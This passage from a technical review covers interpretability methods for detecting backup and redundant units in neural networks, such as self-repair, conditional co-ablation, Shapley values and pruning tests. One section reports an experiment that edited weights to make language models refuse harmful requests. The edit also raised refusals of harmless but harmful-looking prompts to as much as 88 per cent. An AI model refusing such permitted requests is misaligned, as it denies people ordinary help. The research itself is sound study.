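To get more points, they asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set a core neuron to various values and expressed each value v as a dose,

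λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a),

where a is the neuron's normal activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the partner, and m is halfway between them. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value.

An ordinary ablation can amount to almost any dose on this scale. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting it to 5, the average, is a dose of 0 for both. Setting it to zero is a dose of −5 for the true statement and +5 for the false one, so the signal becomes five times as large in both cases but is reversed only for the true statement.

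For each later unit, Ahmad and colleagues measured E, its contribution to the right verdict, and fitted

E = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight and contributes more as the core's signal is removed. If γ is positive, the unit is a relay and contributes less, which adds to the damage.

In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, one neuron has an own contribution of about −1.8 and a γ of about −1.2. It lowers the margin for the right verdict by about 3 logits in the intact model and by 1.8 at a dose of 0. An experimenter who removed the core's signal would record a repair of 1.2 logits from this neuron, even though it lowers the margin throughout.

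Of the 81 later units they tested, most of them single neurons, 68 had a reliable slope, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The lines also predicted the results well for two intermediate doses left out of the fit, explaining between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Slope strength was related to how closely the weights of the core and the later unit were aligned, which supports the idea that the connection exists before any ablation.

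Ahmad and colleagues counted a unit among the 68 if its slope was reliably different from zero, however well the line fitted, so the count does not show that all 68 responded linearly. In the simpler version of the fit, the line explained less than a tenth of the variation for two of the 68. The researchers acknowledge that a curve predicted the intermediate doses better than the line did, although the curvature was small. Their evidence shows that the response is smooth and roughly linear for doses between −1 and 1. Below −1, the response levels off for most units, so the line poorly predicts the effect of zero ablations that correspond to a dose of −5.

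### Do the three accounts conflict?

Estimates of how much normalisation contributes conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different interventions. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling could explain at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the units they checked, whereas Rushing and Nanda reported 30 per cent. Deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream, but Ahmad and colleagues swapped one activation for another, which need not shrink it. They say their result doesn't carry over to deletions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* partly fills this gap by deleting the name movers while keeping every LayerNorm divisor at its original value. The backups kept about 80 per cent of their increase in importance, so rescaling explains only a modest part of their response.

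The best evidence suggests that backups respond in proportion to the damage rather than switching on suddenly, though this is harder to settle. *Conditional Co-Ablation* weakened the name movers in four equal steps instead of removing them at once. The average effect of ablating a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104, with no sign of a threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, using heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the circuit's ten heads in later layers, seven fitted the account, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, had a slope of −0.886, more than twice the combined slopes of the other nine. This suggests that most of the repair came from weaker opposition, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* attributes about half of it to the backup heads.

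The two studies also differ on backup head 10.6. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents it as a clear example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. Both results may be right, since the first experiment zeroed three heads and measured direct contributions, while the second swapped the values of two heads and measured total effects.

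For a pruning test, whether the later unit can contribute anything of its own matters more than whether the response is a straight line. Suppose an earlier unit supplies p = 1, and a later unit subtracts 0.7p. In the second row of the table, the later unit also has 0.8 of its own to contribute. The other columns show the output.

| Later unit | Intact | Earlier unit removed | Later unit removed | Both removed |
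|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7p | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 − 0.7p | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the earlier unit lowers the output by 0.3 in both rows, with 0.7 of self-repair in each. In the first row, removing both units also lowers the output by 0.3, so the small effect of removing the earlier unit alone was a fair guide to the effect of pruning both. In the second row, removing both lowers the output by 1.1, although the single-unit effects are only 0.3 and 0.1. The later unit in this row is a backup, but its response is still a fixed, linear opposition.

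The strongest counterweight in each of the four larger models resembles the first row, because its contribution was negative. The name movers and their backups resemble the second row, because removing both groups did far more damage than removing either one alone. So even if apparent repair is always a standing opposition, as Ahmad and colleagues propose, removing each unit alone could still have a small effect while removing the whole set has a large one. Ahmad and colleagues tested one true-or-false task and one circuit in a small model, and they chose most of the units because the units' weights favoured words about truth or falsehood. It is still unknown how often networks contain the second kind of pair.

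## Which experiments can reveal redundant neurons?

Removing units one at a time cannot distinguish a redundant pair from a pair that does nothing. Every method that can distinguish them measures a unit's effect while other units are removed. These methods differ in which units they remove and how many combinations they try, which largely determines how much compute they need. Below, one run means passing all the test inputs through the model under a single intervention.

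### Removing units together

The experiment that takes the least compute removes a whole set of units at once, with only one run besides the intact one. A large joint effect shows that the output depends on something in the set, even if it depends on no single member. But the experiment does not show which members matter, and it misses any backup outside the set. For instance, removing the three name movers in GPT-2 Small has little effect unless their backups are removed too.

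Two more runs, each removing one neuron of a pair, let us calculate the pair's interaction, which is the effect of removing both neurons minus the effects of removing each alone. The interaction is 1 in the capped network, y = min(1, a + b), and 0 for two idle neurons or two whose contributions add. It can also be negative, as when each neuron contributes only if the other is present. For example, if y = a × b, removing either neuron or both takes y from 1 to 0, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

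A positive interaction does not always mean that one unit can replace another. Suppose an earlier unit supplies 1 and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7. The joint effect is 0.3 and the individual effects are 0.3 and −0.7, so the interaction is 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.7, even though the later unit contributes nothing of its own. If the later unit also supplies 0.8 of its own, the interaction is still 0.7, but the joint effect rises from 0.3 to 1.1. Both the interaction and the joint effect are therefore worth reporting.

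Testing every pair soon becomes impractical. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, and the 250,880 MLP neurons of Mishra's 1.5-billion-parameter model form about 31 billion. Testing pairs may also miss some redundancy. If three neurons feed the cap, any one of them can keep the output at 1, so every pair has an interaction of zero and only removing all three reveals the redundancy. A search through trios would also miss the groups of four neurons in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, which did serious damage only when all four were removed.

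### Restoring a unit in a damaged model

An experimenter can also start from a damaged model and restore one unit's normal activation. Like removal, this takes one run per unit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why removal and restoration miss different things. It divides the ways several units can feed a later one into three kinds of gate. In an OR gate any one of the units is enough, in an AND gate all of them are necessary, and in an ADDER gate each makes its own contribution.

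They built a small example of each gate from two attention heads. In the table, both heads output 1, except that *b* outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. The last four columns show how much the output falls when one head is removed from the intact model, or rises when one head is restored while the other is still missing.

| Gate | Output | Remove *a* | Remove *b* | Restore *a* | Restore *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
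| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | max(0, a + b) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The OR gate is the same case as the capped network. Removal misses both heads because either one can produce the output without the other, while restoration detects both because restoring either one brings the output back. In the AND gate, removing one head stops the output, but restoring one has no effect while the other is missing. The interaction of the pair is a head's restoration effect minus its removal effect, which is 1, −1 and 0 in the three rows.

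Most methods for finding circuits use only removal. According to Chen and colleagues, methods that estimate removal effects from gradients find neither input to an OR gate. Methods that test connections one by one, leaving out each one that seems unimportant, find one input, and the order of the search determines which. Chen and colleagues propose searching by both removal and restoration, which roughly doubles the computation. They classify connections that only removal finds as AND, those that only restoration finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER.

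On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, deleting the connections found by the combined search did more damage than deleting the same number found by removal alone, so the combined search had left fewer substitutes behind. In indirect object identification, the OR gates mostly joined heads that do the same job, such as several heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while the AND gates joined heads with different jobs. This is good evidence that the OR label identifies real redundancy.

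The labels are less reliable for any single connection. Effects vary in size, so a connection counts as OR if its restoration effect is large enough to be listed and its removal effect is slightly too small. If one list is longer than the other, ADDER connections get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues keep the two lists equally long. The share of OR connections therefore depends partly on where they cut off the lists, and it also differed between search methods.

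Restoration also misses backup units that are inactive because another unit suppresses them. None of the three gates includes this kind of suppression, but the backup network does, with b = 1 − a and y = a + b. In the intact run *b* is 0, so restoring its normal activation inserts a 0 and has no effect. To find such a backup, one has to remove the unit that suppresses it and let the backup respond.

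### Conditional co-ablation

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* does exactly this. Someone first supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. The score of every other unit u is then

growth = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S in place.

In the backup network, with *a* as the primary set, removing *b* changes nothing while *a* is present but lowers the output by 1 once *a* is gone, so *b* has a growth of 1. An idle neuron has a growth of 0, and so does a neuron whose removal has the same effect whether or not *a* is present.

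Removing a unit from a language model can change every logit, so the method measures the size of the effect as the variance of these changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. If removing a unit adds 1 to every logit, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the model's predictions stay the same. The measure does not require a known correct answer.

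Scoring n units takes 2n + 1 runs in addition to the intact run, with one to remove S and two for each unit. The 141 heads of GPT-2 Small that are not name movers therefore take 283 runs. With 48 prompts on one GPU, scoring took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 6 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 heads. Scoring 250,000 individual neurons would take about 500,000 runs.

The method also captures interactions that involve more than two units. If S contains *a* and *c*, the change in u's effect is

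interaction(u, a) + interaction(u, c) + interaction(u, a, c),

where the last term is whatever the trio adds beyond its pairs and single units. For three neurons under a cap, the first two terms are 0 and the third is 1. One comparison measures the whole sum, though positive and negative terms can cancel within it. Measuring only the pairs in GPT-2 Small would have taken 567 runs, twice as many, and found the backups slightly less well.

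#### Why intact-model scores can fail

*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a short proof that some scores cannot identify a silent backup. Suppose the output is

y = q + (1 − q) × b,

where q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing. The neuron *b* has an activation of 1, and so does another neuron, *n*, which is connected to nothing. In the intact model y is 1, and removing either *b* or *n* leaves it there. The gradient for *b* is 1 − q, which is 0, and the gradient for *n* is also 0. The two neurons therefore have the same activation, gradient and single-unit effect, and any score calculated from these three numbers must treat them alike. But once the primary set is gone, y equals b, so removing *b* takes the output from 1 to 0 while removing *n* still does nothing.

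The proof does not cover every way to distinguish *b* from *n* without removing the primary set. Reading the weights would show that *n* has no connections. Integrated gradients would also distinguish them if q and *b* rose together from 0, because the path would include states in which q is less than 1. The method would give *b* a score of 0.5 and *n* a score of 0.

#### Finding the known backups

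The main test was whether the score could find the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small among the 141 candidates. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single-unit effect | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 0.665 |
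| Effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Conditional co-ablation correctly ordered about 1,001 of the 1,064 possible pairs of a backup head and another head. GradDrop, Kramár and colleagues' correction for cancelling effects, was the best attribution method applied to the intact model, and it ordered about 708 pairs correctly.

Because there are so few backups, a ranking with a high ROC-AUC can still contain mistakes near the top. Only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were known backups. However, holding all eight at their original outputs after removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups. The highest-scoring heads therefore contributed to the repair as a group, and some of the other four may be unrecorded backups.

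Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, and gradient methods can make the same comparison. The difference between GradDrop scores before and after removing the name movers had a ROC-AUC of 0.938. Plain attribution patching reached 0.911 with only a few passes through the model, so it is more practical for large numbers of neurons, although the experiment tested only heads.

Two other scores from the intact model did nearly as well or better. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked the name movers' gave 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attended to the correct name gave 0.96. These results don't contradict the proof, because both scores use information about the circuit that the proof leaves out. A researcher who already knows what the primary units do may be able to find likely backups without ablation, then use conditional co-ablation to check them.

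#### The need for a primary set

The result depends on removing heads that do a particular job, not on damaging the network in general. As a control, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in how much damage their removal did, how far it shifted the output, and their depth in the network. With each of these as the primary set, ROC-AUC averaged 0.40 (standard deviation 0.13), so the backups ranked slightly below other heads.

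This is also the method's main limitation, because someone must supply the primary set. The set need not be complete, since one name mover was enough for a ROC-AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74. Trying each unit in turn as the primary would mean testing every pair, and would miss backups that respond only when several units are removed.

Evidence from other models is encouraging but less specific. In eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, the primary set was the four strongest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the first time. The researchers removed these together with ten heads chosen by each method, and compared the damage with that from ten random heads. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation caused more damage than random ones in all eight models, with an average ratio of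 6.70 across model families. However, GradDrop did just as well, at 6.86, without a primary set. Heads that already mattered in the intact model also raise this ratio, so it cannot show that conditional co-ablation found backups in these models.

A more direct test measured how much each head contributed to repair after the loss of each of four primary sets, using three kinds of prompt per set. The rank correlation between the scores and repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

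### Averaging over all combinations

Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a reward among people who earned it together, avoid the choice of a primary set by averaging over every possible set. If V(T) is the model's performance when only the units in T are working, the value of unit i among n units is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(T with i) − V(T)] / C(n − 1, |T|).

The sum runs over every set T of the other units, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets the same size as T. This gives each set size equal weight. Removing a unit from the intact model measures only the term in which T contains all the other units. The term in which T is empty measures what the unit can do by itself.

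Neuroscientists used Shapley values for this purpose well before researchers applied them to large artificial networks. *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (Keinan, Kaufman et al., 2004) starts from the premise that finding which parts of a network cause a function requires damaging several parts together. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank et al., 2004) presents multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis and applies it to a neurophysiological model and to experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of the brain.

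The number of combinations makes these experiments difficult. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention*, a study of stroke patients, divided the brain into 12 elements, with 11 bundles of nerve fibres and the rest of the brain as the twelfth. Even 12 elements have 4,096 combinations, and patients' injuries do not cover them all, so the study estimated the values. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

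Random sampling makes it possible to estimate Shapley values. Researchers remove the units one at a time in random order and record how much performance drops at each step. With n units, each order takes n runs and gives one sample per unit. Averaging a unit's samples over many orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used two shortcuts to score the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. They stopped removing filters once performance had almost vanished, and they eventually sampled only the filters whose confidence intervals didn't yet show whether they belonged in the top 100. Each shortcut reduced computation about tenfold. In a smaller network, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the same shortcuts.

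Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing 20 cut it to 8 per cent, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou had to remove about 30 filters to reduce accuracy to chance when they ranked filters by Shapley value, but twice as many when they ranked them by conductance. Shapley values were also better than single-unit effects at identifying filters that matter to a particular class.

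These results concern the top of the ranking, where the sampling also concentrates. For low-scored units, the Shapley value has three weaknesses. First, it does not distinguish redundancy from dependence, since each head has a value of 0.5 in both the OR gate and the AND gate above.

Second, redundancy dilutes a neuron's Shapley value. If any one of 1,000 neurons can supply an output of 1, each has a value of 0.001, and a threshold of 0.01 would discard them all. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* makes the same point with an orchestra, where the string section has a large value but each string player has a small one because the others can cover for them. Ghorbani and Zou trained a network with dropout, which encourages redundancy, and found that its filters had values closer to zero. The network kept working until they had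 removed almost half of its filters, starting with those with the lowest values.

Third, the average can miss redundancy in a fragile network. Suppose a network stops working once 5 per cent of its units are removed. In a random removal order, an irreplaceable unit falls within the first 5 per cent one time in 20, and its removal affects the average only in those cases. Removing a redundant pair affects the average only if both units fall within the first 5 per cent, which happens one time in 400, and the effect is split between the two units. Each therefore gets a fortieth of the irreplaceable unit's value, although removing the pair does as much damage as removing the irreplaceable unit.

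### Removing parts to any degree

The most demanding approach requires that anything labelled unimportant can be weakened or removed in any combination. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, apply this to pieces of weight matrices instead of neurons. Each piece reads one direction in a layer's input and writes one direction in its output, and the pieces add up to the original weights. For each input, a small trained network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece, and the method multiplies the piece by

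m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 may end up at any strength. Training adjusts the pieces and their importances so that the output stays the same whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty keeps the importances as low as possible.

If *a* and *b* were two such pieces feeding the capped output, they could not both have an importance of 0, because their random strengths would add up to less than 1 half of the time. The output stays at 1 if one has an importance of 1 and the other 0, or if each has 0.5, since their strengths then always add up to at least 1. The penalty is the sum of the importances after each is raised to a power p, so it is smaller for crediting one piece if p is below 1 and smaller for sharing the credit if p is above 1.

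In the backup network, the criterion even allows *b* to have an importance of 1 and *a* an importance of 0, because weakening *a* makes *b* rise to compensate and the output never changes. The reverse assignment works equally well, so the criterion cannot identify which of the two was active.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with only small errors. The largest network had three layers and 51 neurons in total. The method requires a training run that uses at least one randomly weakened version of the network at every step.

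Random weakening can miss redundancy among many pieces. Suppose any one of ten pieces can keep the output at 1, and all ten have an importance of 0. The output drops only when their random strengths add up to less than 1, which happens about once in 3.6 million draws. The successor method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore also searches for the most damaging combination, by repeatedly adjusting the strengths of unimportant pieces to change the output as much as possible. This should find rare failures much faster, but the search follows gradients, so it would get no guidance where small changes in strength don't affect the output at all.

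The successor method divided a language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were important for any one token. Randomly weakening the rest raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84. Removing them completely raised it to 2.94, which corresponds to an increase in perplexity from about 15 to 19. This increase is modest given that 98 per cent of the active pieces were switched off, but it is not near zero.

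Deliberately chosen combinations did far more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the model's text was still not complete nonsense, but after 160 steps its predictions had moved about 30 times further from the original on the measure the researchers used. This damage may come partly from real redundancy that the labels missed and partly from thousands of tiny effects that the search lined up in the same direction. The total damage does not show how much comes from each source. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

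## If a relevance ranking passes the test, has it found the neurons the network uses?

If a network keeps working without its low-scored units, that does not show that the remaining units are the ones it used before pruning. Keeping a different set of units might have worked just as well, and some of the remaining units may have contributed nothing until the others were removed.

### Four properties of a set of units

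Take the capped network, in which *a* or *b* alone can keep the output y at 1, and add a third neuron, *c*, that is connected to nothing. A ranking with *a* at the top leads an experimenter to remove *b* and *c*. The output stays at 1, so the ranking passes. There are four different things one might now want to say about the set that remains, {*a*}:

- A set is sufficient if the output survives the removal of everything else. {*a*} is sufficient.
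- A set is necessary if the output does not survive the removal of the set itself. {*a*} is not necessary, because *b* can supply the output.
- A set is specific if random sets of the same size, with the same number of units from each layer, do not give the same result. {*a*} is hardly specific, because two of the three neurons would do.
- A set is unique if no other set of that size or smaller is sufficient. {*a*} is not unique, because {*b*} is sufficient too.

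Pruning the least relevant units first directly tests whether the remaining units are sufficient, and random controls test specificity. Testing necessity requires removing the high-scored units, and the result applies only to the whole set. For example, removing *a* and *b* together takes y to 0, which shows that the output needs at least one of them, but not that it needs both.

A pruning test cannot show that the neurons it keeps are the only sufficient set, because that would require ruling out every other set. If any one of ten neurons can supply the output, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible selections are sufficient, and ten of those contain just one neuron. Researchers can check every candidate in very small networks, where *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests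 that the problem persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The extent of the problem may depend on the question, since Yavuz found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Rankings that pass with different neurons

Yeom and colleagues noticed that pruning by LRP and pruning by weight size both largely preserved their toy networks' decisions, so they expected the two rankings to pick many of the same neurons. They measured the overlap for the first 250 of the 3,000 neurons in each ranking and for all 1,000 that they removed. The table gives average percentages.

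| Task | Shared among first 250 | Shared among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.2 | 38.1 |
| Circles | 3.3 | 42.4 |
| Four classes | 9.8 | 24.6 |
| Expected by chance | 8.3 | 33.3 |

On the moons task, the first 250 neurons in the two rankings shared 0.5 neurons on average, whereas two random selections would share about 21. Yeom and colleagues describe the results as "valid, yet completely different pruning solutions". "Completely different" is a little strong for the full sets of 1,000 neurons, which still overlapped only about as much as unrelated rankings would.

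Two rankings can also overlap heavily and still perform differently. On the moons task, LRP shared 63.9 per cent of its 1,000 neurons with activation times gradient, which did far more damage. LRP shared much less with weight size, which did almost as well as LRP.

On the moons task, the two rankings together picked out 1,619 different neurons. Such different sets may have been removable because most of these neurons were idle, or because many were redundant and either set could be removed as long as enough of the other stayed. Removing all 1,619 at once would help distinguish these explanations. Redundancy is plausible because Yeom and colleagues trained the networks with dropout after the first layer, and dropout encourages redundancy.

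### Different rows, the same refusals

Eswar and colleagues also found little overlap between two rankings in language models, in an experiment that removed high-scored rows instead of low-scored ones. They wanted to make the models refuse harmful requests more often. Using 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they measured how strongly each weight row favoured words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", over words that begin a refusal. They then scored each row as

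score = (rank on harmful prompts − rank on harmless prompts) − λ × rank on ordinary text.

The first two ranks compare how strongly rows push towards compliance. The last term protects rows that the model needs for ordinary text, and λ sets the strength of this protection. Eswar and colleagues zeroed the highest-scored rows and tested the models on new prompts.

Qwen3-8B's refusal rate for crime-related requests rose from 36.2 per cent to 97.4 per cent with LRP and to 90.6 per cent with integrated gradients. Yet the two methods shared only about 9 per cent of the rows in their top 1 per cent. Across four models and five kinds of harmful request, the overlap was 6 to 11 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for a random selection.

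The top rows were also in different parts of the network. For hateful requests to LLaMA-3.1-8B, 44 per cent of LRP's top rows were in the last third of the layers, while 40 per cent of those chosen by integrated gradients were in the first third. The two rankings therefore conflict if they are used to identify which layers determine whether the model refuses.

Eswar and colleagues show that many different edits can produce refusal, and conclude that refusal is redundant. But this is not redundancy in the sense that one unit can replace another. If two sets of rows were backups for each other, zeroing either one would leave the model as compliant as before, but here it made the model refuse. Similarly, in a network with y = a × b, removing either neuron takes the output to zero, although neither can replace the other. The small set of rows that the methods share may also account for some of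 the effect, which one could check by zeroing only the rows they do not share.

To test specificity, Eswar and colleagues compared LRP's choices in LLaMA-3.1-8B with three random selections that had the same number of rows in each layer. The model refused crime-related requests 92.6 per cent of the time with LRP's rows zeroed and 26.4 per cent with random rows zeroed. It refused hateful requests 81.4 per cent of the time with LRP's rows zeroed, 27.4 per cent with random rows zeroed and 48.8 per cent when unedited. The choice of rows within each layer therefore affected how often the model refused.

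That result does not show that the edit affects only harmful requests. Harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones were refused at most 8 per cent of the time after the edits for hate and crime. But on 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals rose from about 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent. The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 22 to 34 points.

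Eswar and colleagues claim only that their rows are sufficient to install refusal and specific, meaning that they outperform the random selections. They say explicitly that they do not claim the rows are necessary or unique, and that treating the top rows as the mechanism would require evidence of necessity.

### When pruning wakes inactive neurons

A sufficient set can consist of neurons that contributed nothing to the original output. In the backup network, {*b*} is sufficient because *b* takes over when *a* is removed, even though *b* was inactive in the intact network.

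Earlier researchers had looked for the neurons critical to a network's response by finding the smallest set that preserved it. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues deliberately built a bad version of this search. It scored neurons by the absolute value of activation times gradient, removed the lowest-scored active neuron, rescored the rest and repeated. It never removed inactive neurons, so any that later became active could end up in the final set.

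They ran the search on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. When 10 per cent of neurons remained, about 69 per cent of those had been inactive in the intact network. This figure shows what is possible rather than what pruning normally produces. An existing method, which learns a gate for each neuron while preserving the response, kept about 8 per cent inactive neurons when every gate started fully open. With random starting values, fewer of the neurons it kept had originally been active.

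Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing neurons by their contribution, using either activation times gradient or integrated gradients on the intact network. Both scores are zero for an inactive neuron, so these methods automatically avoid inactive neurons. More convincing evidence for the methods came from generating images that strongly excited the network when it could use only the selected neurons. For a photograph of figs, the neurons chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs, while those chosen by pruning produced something like noise, except when the gates had started fully open.

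The same problem could affect a pruning test of relevance scores. Rescoring after each removal makes it more likely, because a newly active neuron can then gain a high score. An experimenter can guard against this by holding at zero the neurons that were inactive on an input in the intact network while removing the others. If the output then changes, the pruned network was relying on neurons that the intact one did not use.

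### Stable masks and different circuits

One might hope that a search is finding the real mechanism if it gives the same answer every time. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, learn a mask value m between 0 and 1 for each block, attention head and neuron. During training, each unit outputs

m × normal activation + (1 − m) × activation on an altered prompt.

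The training objective rewards masks that preserve the model's behaviour and penalises keeping many units. The final mask either keeps or replaces each unit.

Haider and colleagues repeated this with five random seeds on indirect object identification in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The choice of heads, the share of units kept in each layer and the quality of the output were highly consistent across seeds. They conclude that they recover the same circuits each time. That is reasonable for heads, but they do not report how many individual neurons the five circuits shared, and two circuits can keep the same number of neurons in a layer without keeping the same ones. They also tested consistency across seeds on only one task and one model.

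Even perfect agreement between seeds would not show that a solution is unique, because the same search may repeatedly settle on one of many. LRP was very consistent in the toy networks of Yeom and colleagues. On the moons task, about 95 per cent of the first 250 neurons in its ranking stayed the same when the reference samples changed, although almost none of them were among the first 250 ranked by weight size.

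Comparing different search methods gives a better idea of how much circuits that pass the test can differ. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, the circuit that Haider and colleagues found kept 34 of 144 heads and none in the last layer. An older method that prunes connections kept 82 heads, including 11 of the 12 in the last layer. The smaller circuit was right 95.8 per cent of the time and the larger one 95.2 per cent, so both would pass a test based on accuracy. The larger circuit was more faithful, meaning that its predictions were closer to those of the intact model.

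Different units may still carry out the same mechanism. The heads that survived in the Llama model included some that promote the correct name and others that suppress the repeated one, much like those in GPT-2. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* similarly found that circuits with different structures could implement identical functions. A ranking may therefore help identify the steps of a computation even if it can't show that only these units can perform them.

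### Pruning well and explaining well

The relevance scores that work best for pruning may explain a decision poorly. Hatefi and colleagues tested this by producing heatmaps of important pixels with LRP settings tuned for pruning a vision transformer. These heatmaps were noisier and less focused on the object than heatmaps from settings designed for explanation. They also did worse in a test that altered pixels in order of relevance in about 1,000 images.

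The two aims conflicted less in convolutional networks. Settings designed for explanation allowed 23 per cent of VGG-16's filters to be removed while keeping 95 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 26 per cent for the tuned settings. In ResNet-50, both allowed 45 per cent. Yet the simple LRP rule that worked well for pruning is known to give noisy pixel heatmaps. Hatefi and colleagues suggest that relevance is less noisy in the middle of a network, and that summing it within each filter removes some of the noise. So passing a test on filters is little evidence that the same settings will identify the right pixels.

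Explanations can also change while predictions stay the same. Tan (2024), in *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, removed only the least important neurons and saw no noticeable change in predictive performance, but found the explanations "dramatically corrupted". Tan blames the explanation methods' lack of robustness, but the pruned network might have reached the same predictions in a different way, and an accurate explanation should then change too.

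Tan's result is compatible with the close link Hatefi and colleagues found between heatmap changes and loss of confidence, because a network can become less confident without changing its predictions.

### When any sufficient set will do

The pruning test is still useful. The more sufficient sets a network has, the easier it should be for a ranking to find one, so a ranking that fails badly where others pass has probably put important units near the bottom. The refusal experiment gave a similarly clear negative result for mean activation. Zeroing the rows it ranked highest lowered refusals of hateful requests in LLaMA-3.1-8B from 48.8 to 12.4 per cent, the opposite of the intended effect.

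For compression, any sufficient set of neurons will do, so the choice between sets can depend on how much computation each needs. In the VGG-16 flower classifier that Yeom and colleagues pruned and retrained, pruning by LRP gave an accuracy about 2.5 points higher than pruning by activation times gradient. But the LRP-pruned network needed 4.50 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, compared with 2.38 billion for the other. Someone with a slow processor might reasonably prefer the less accurate network.

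Deleting neurons that are sufficient for an ability may not remove that ability from the network. If *a* and *b* can each supply it, a test that keeps only *a* will correctly find that *a* is sufficient, but deleting *a* from the intact network will leave the ability in place.
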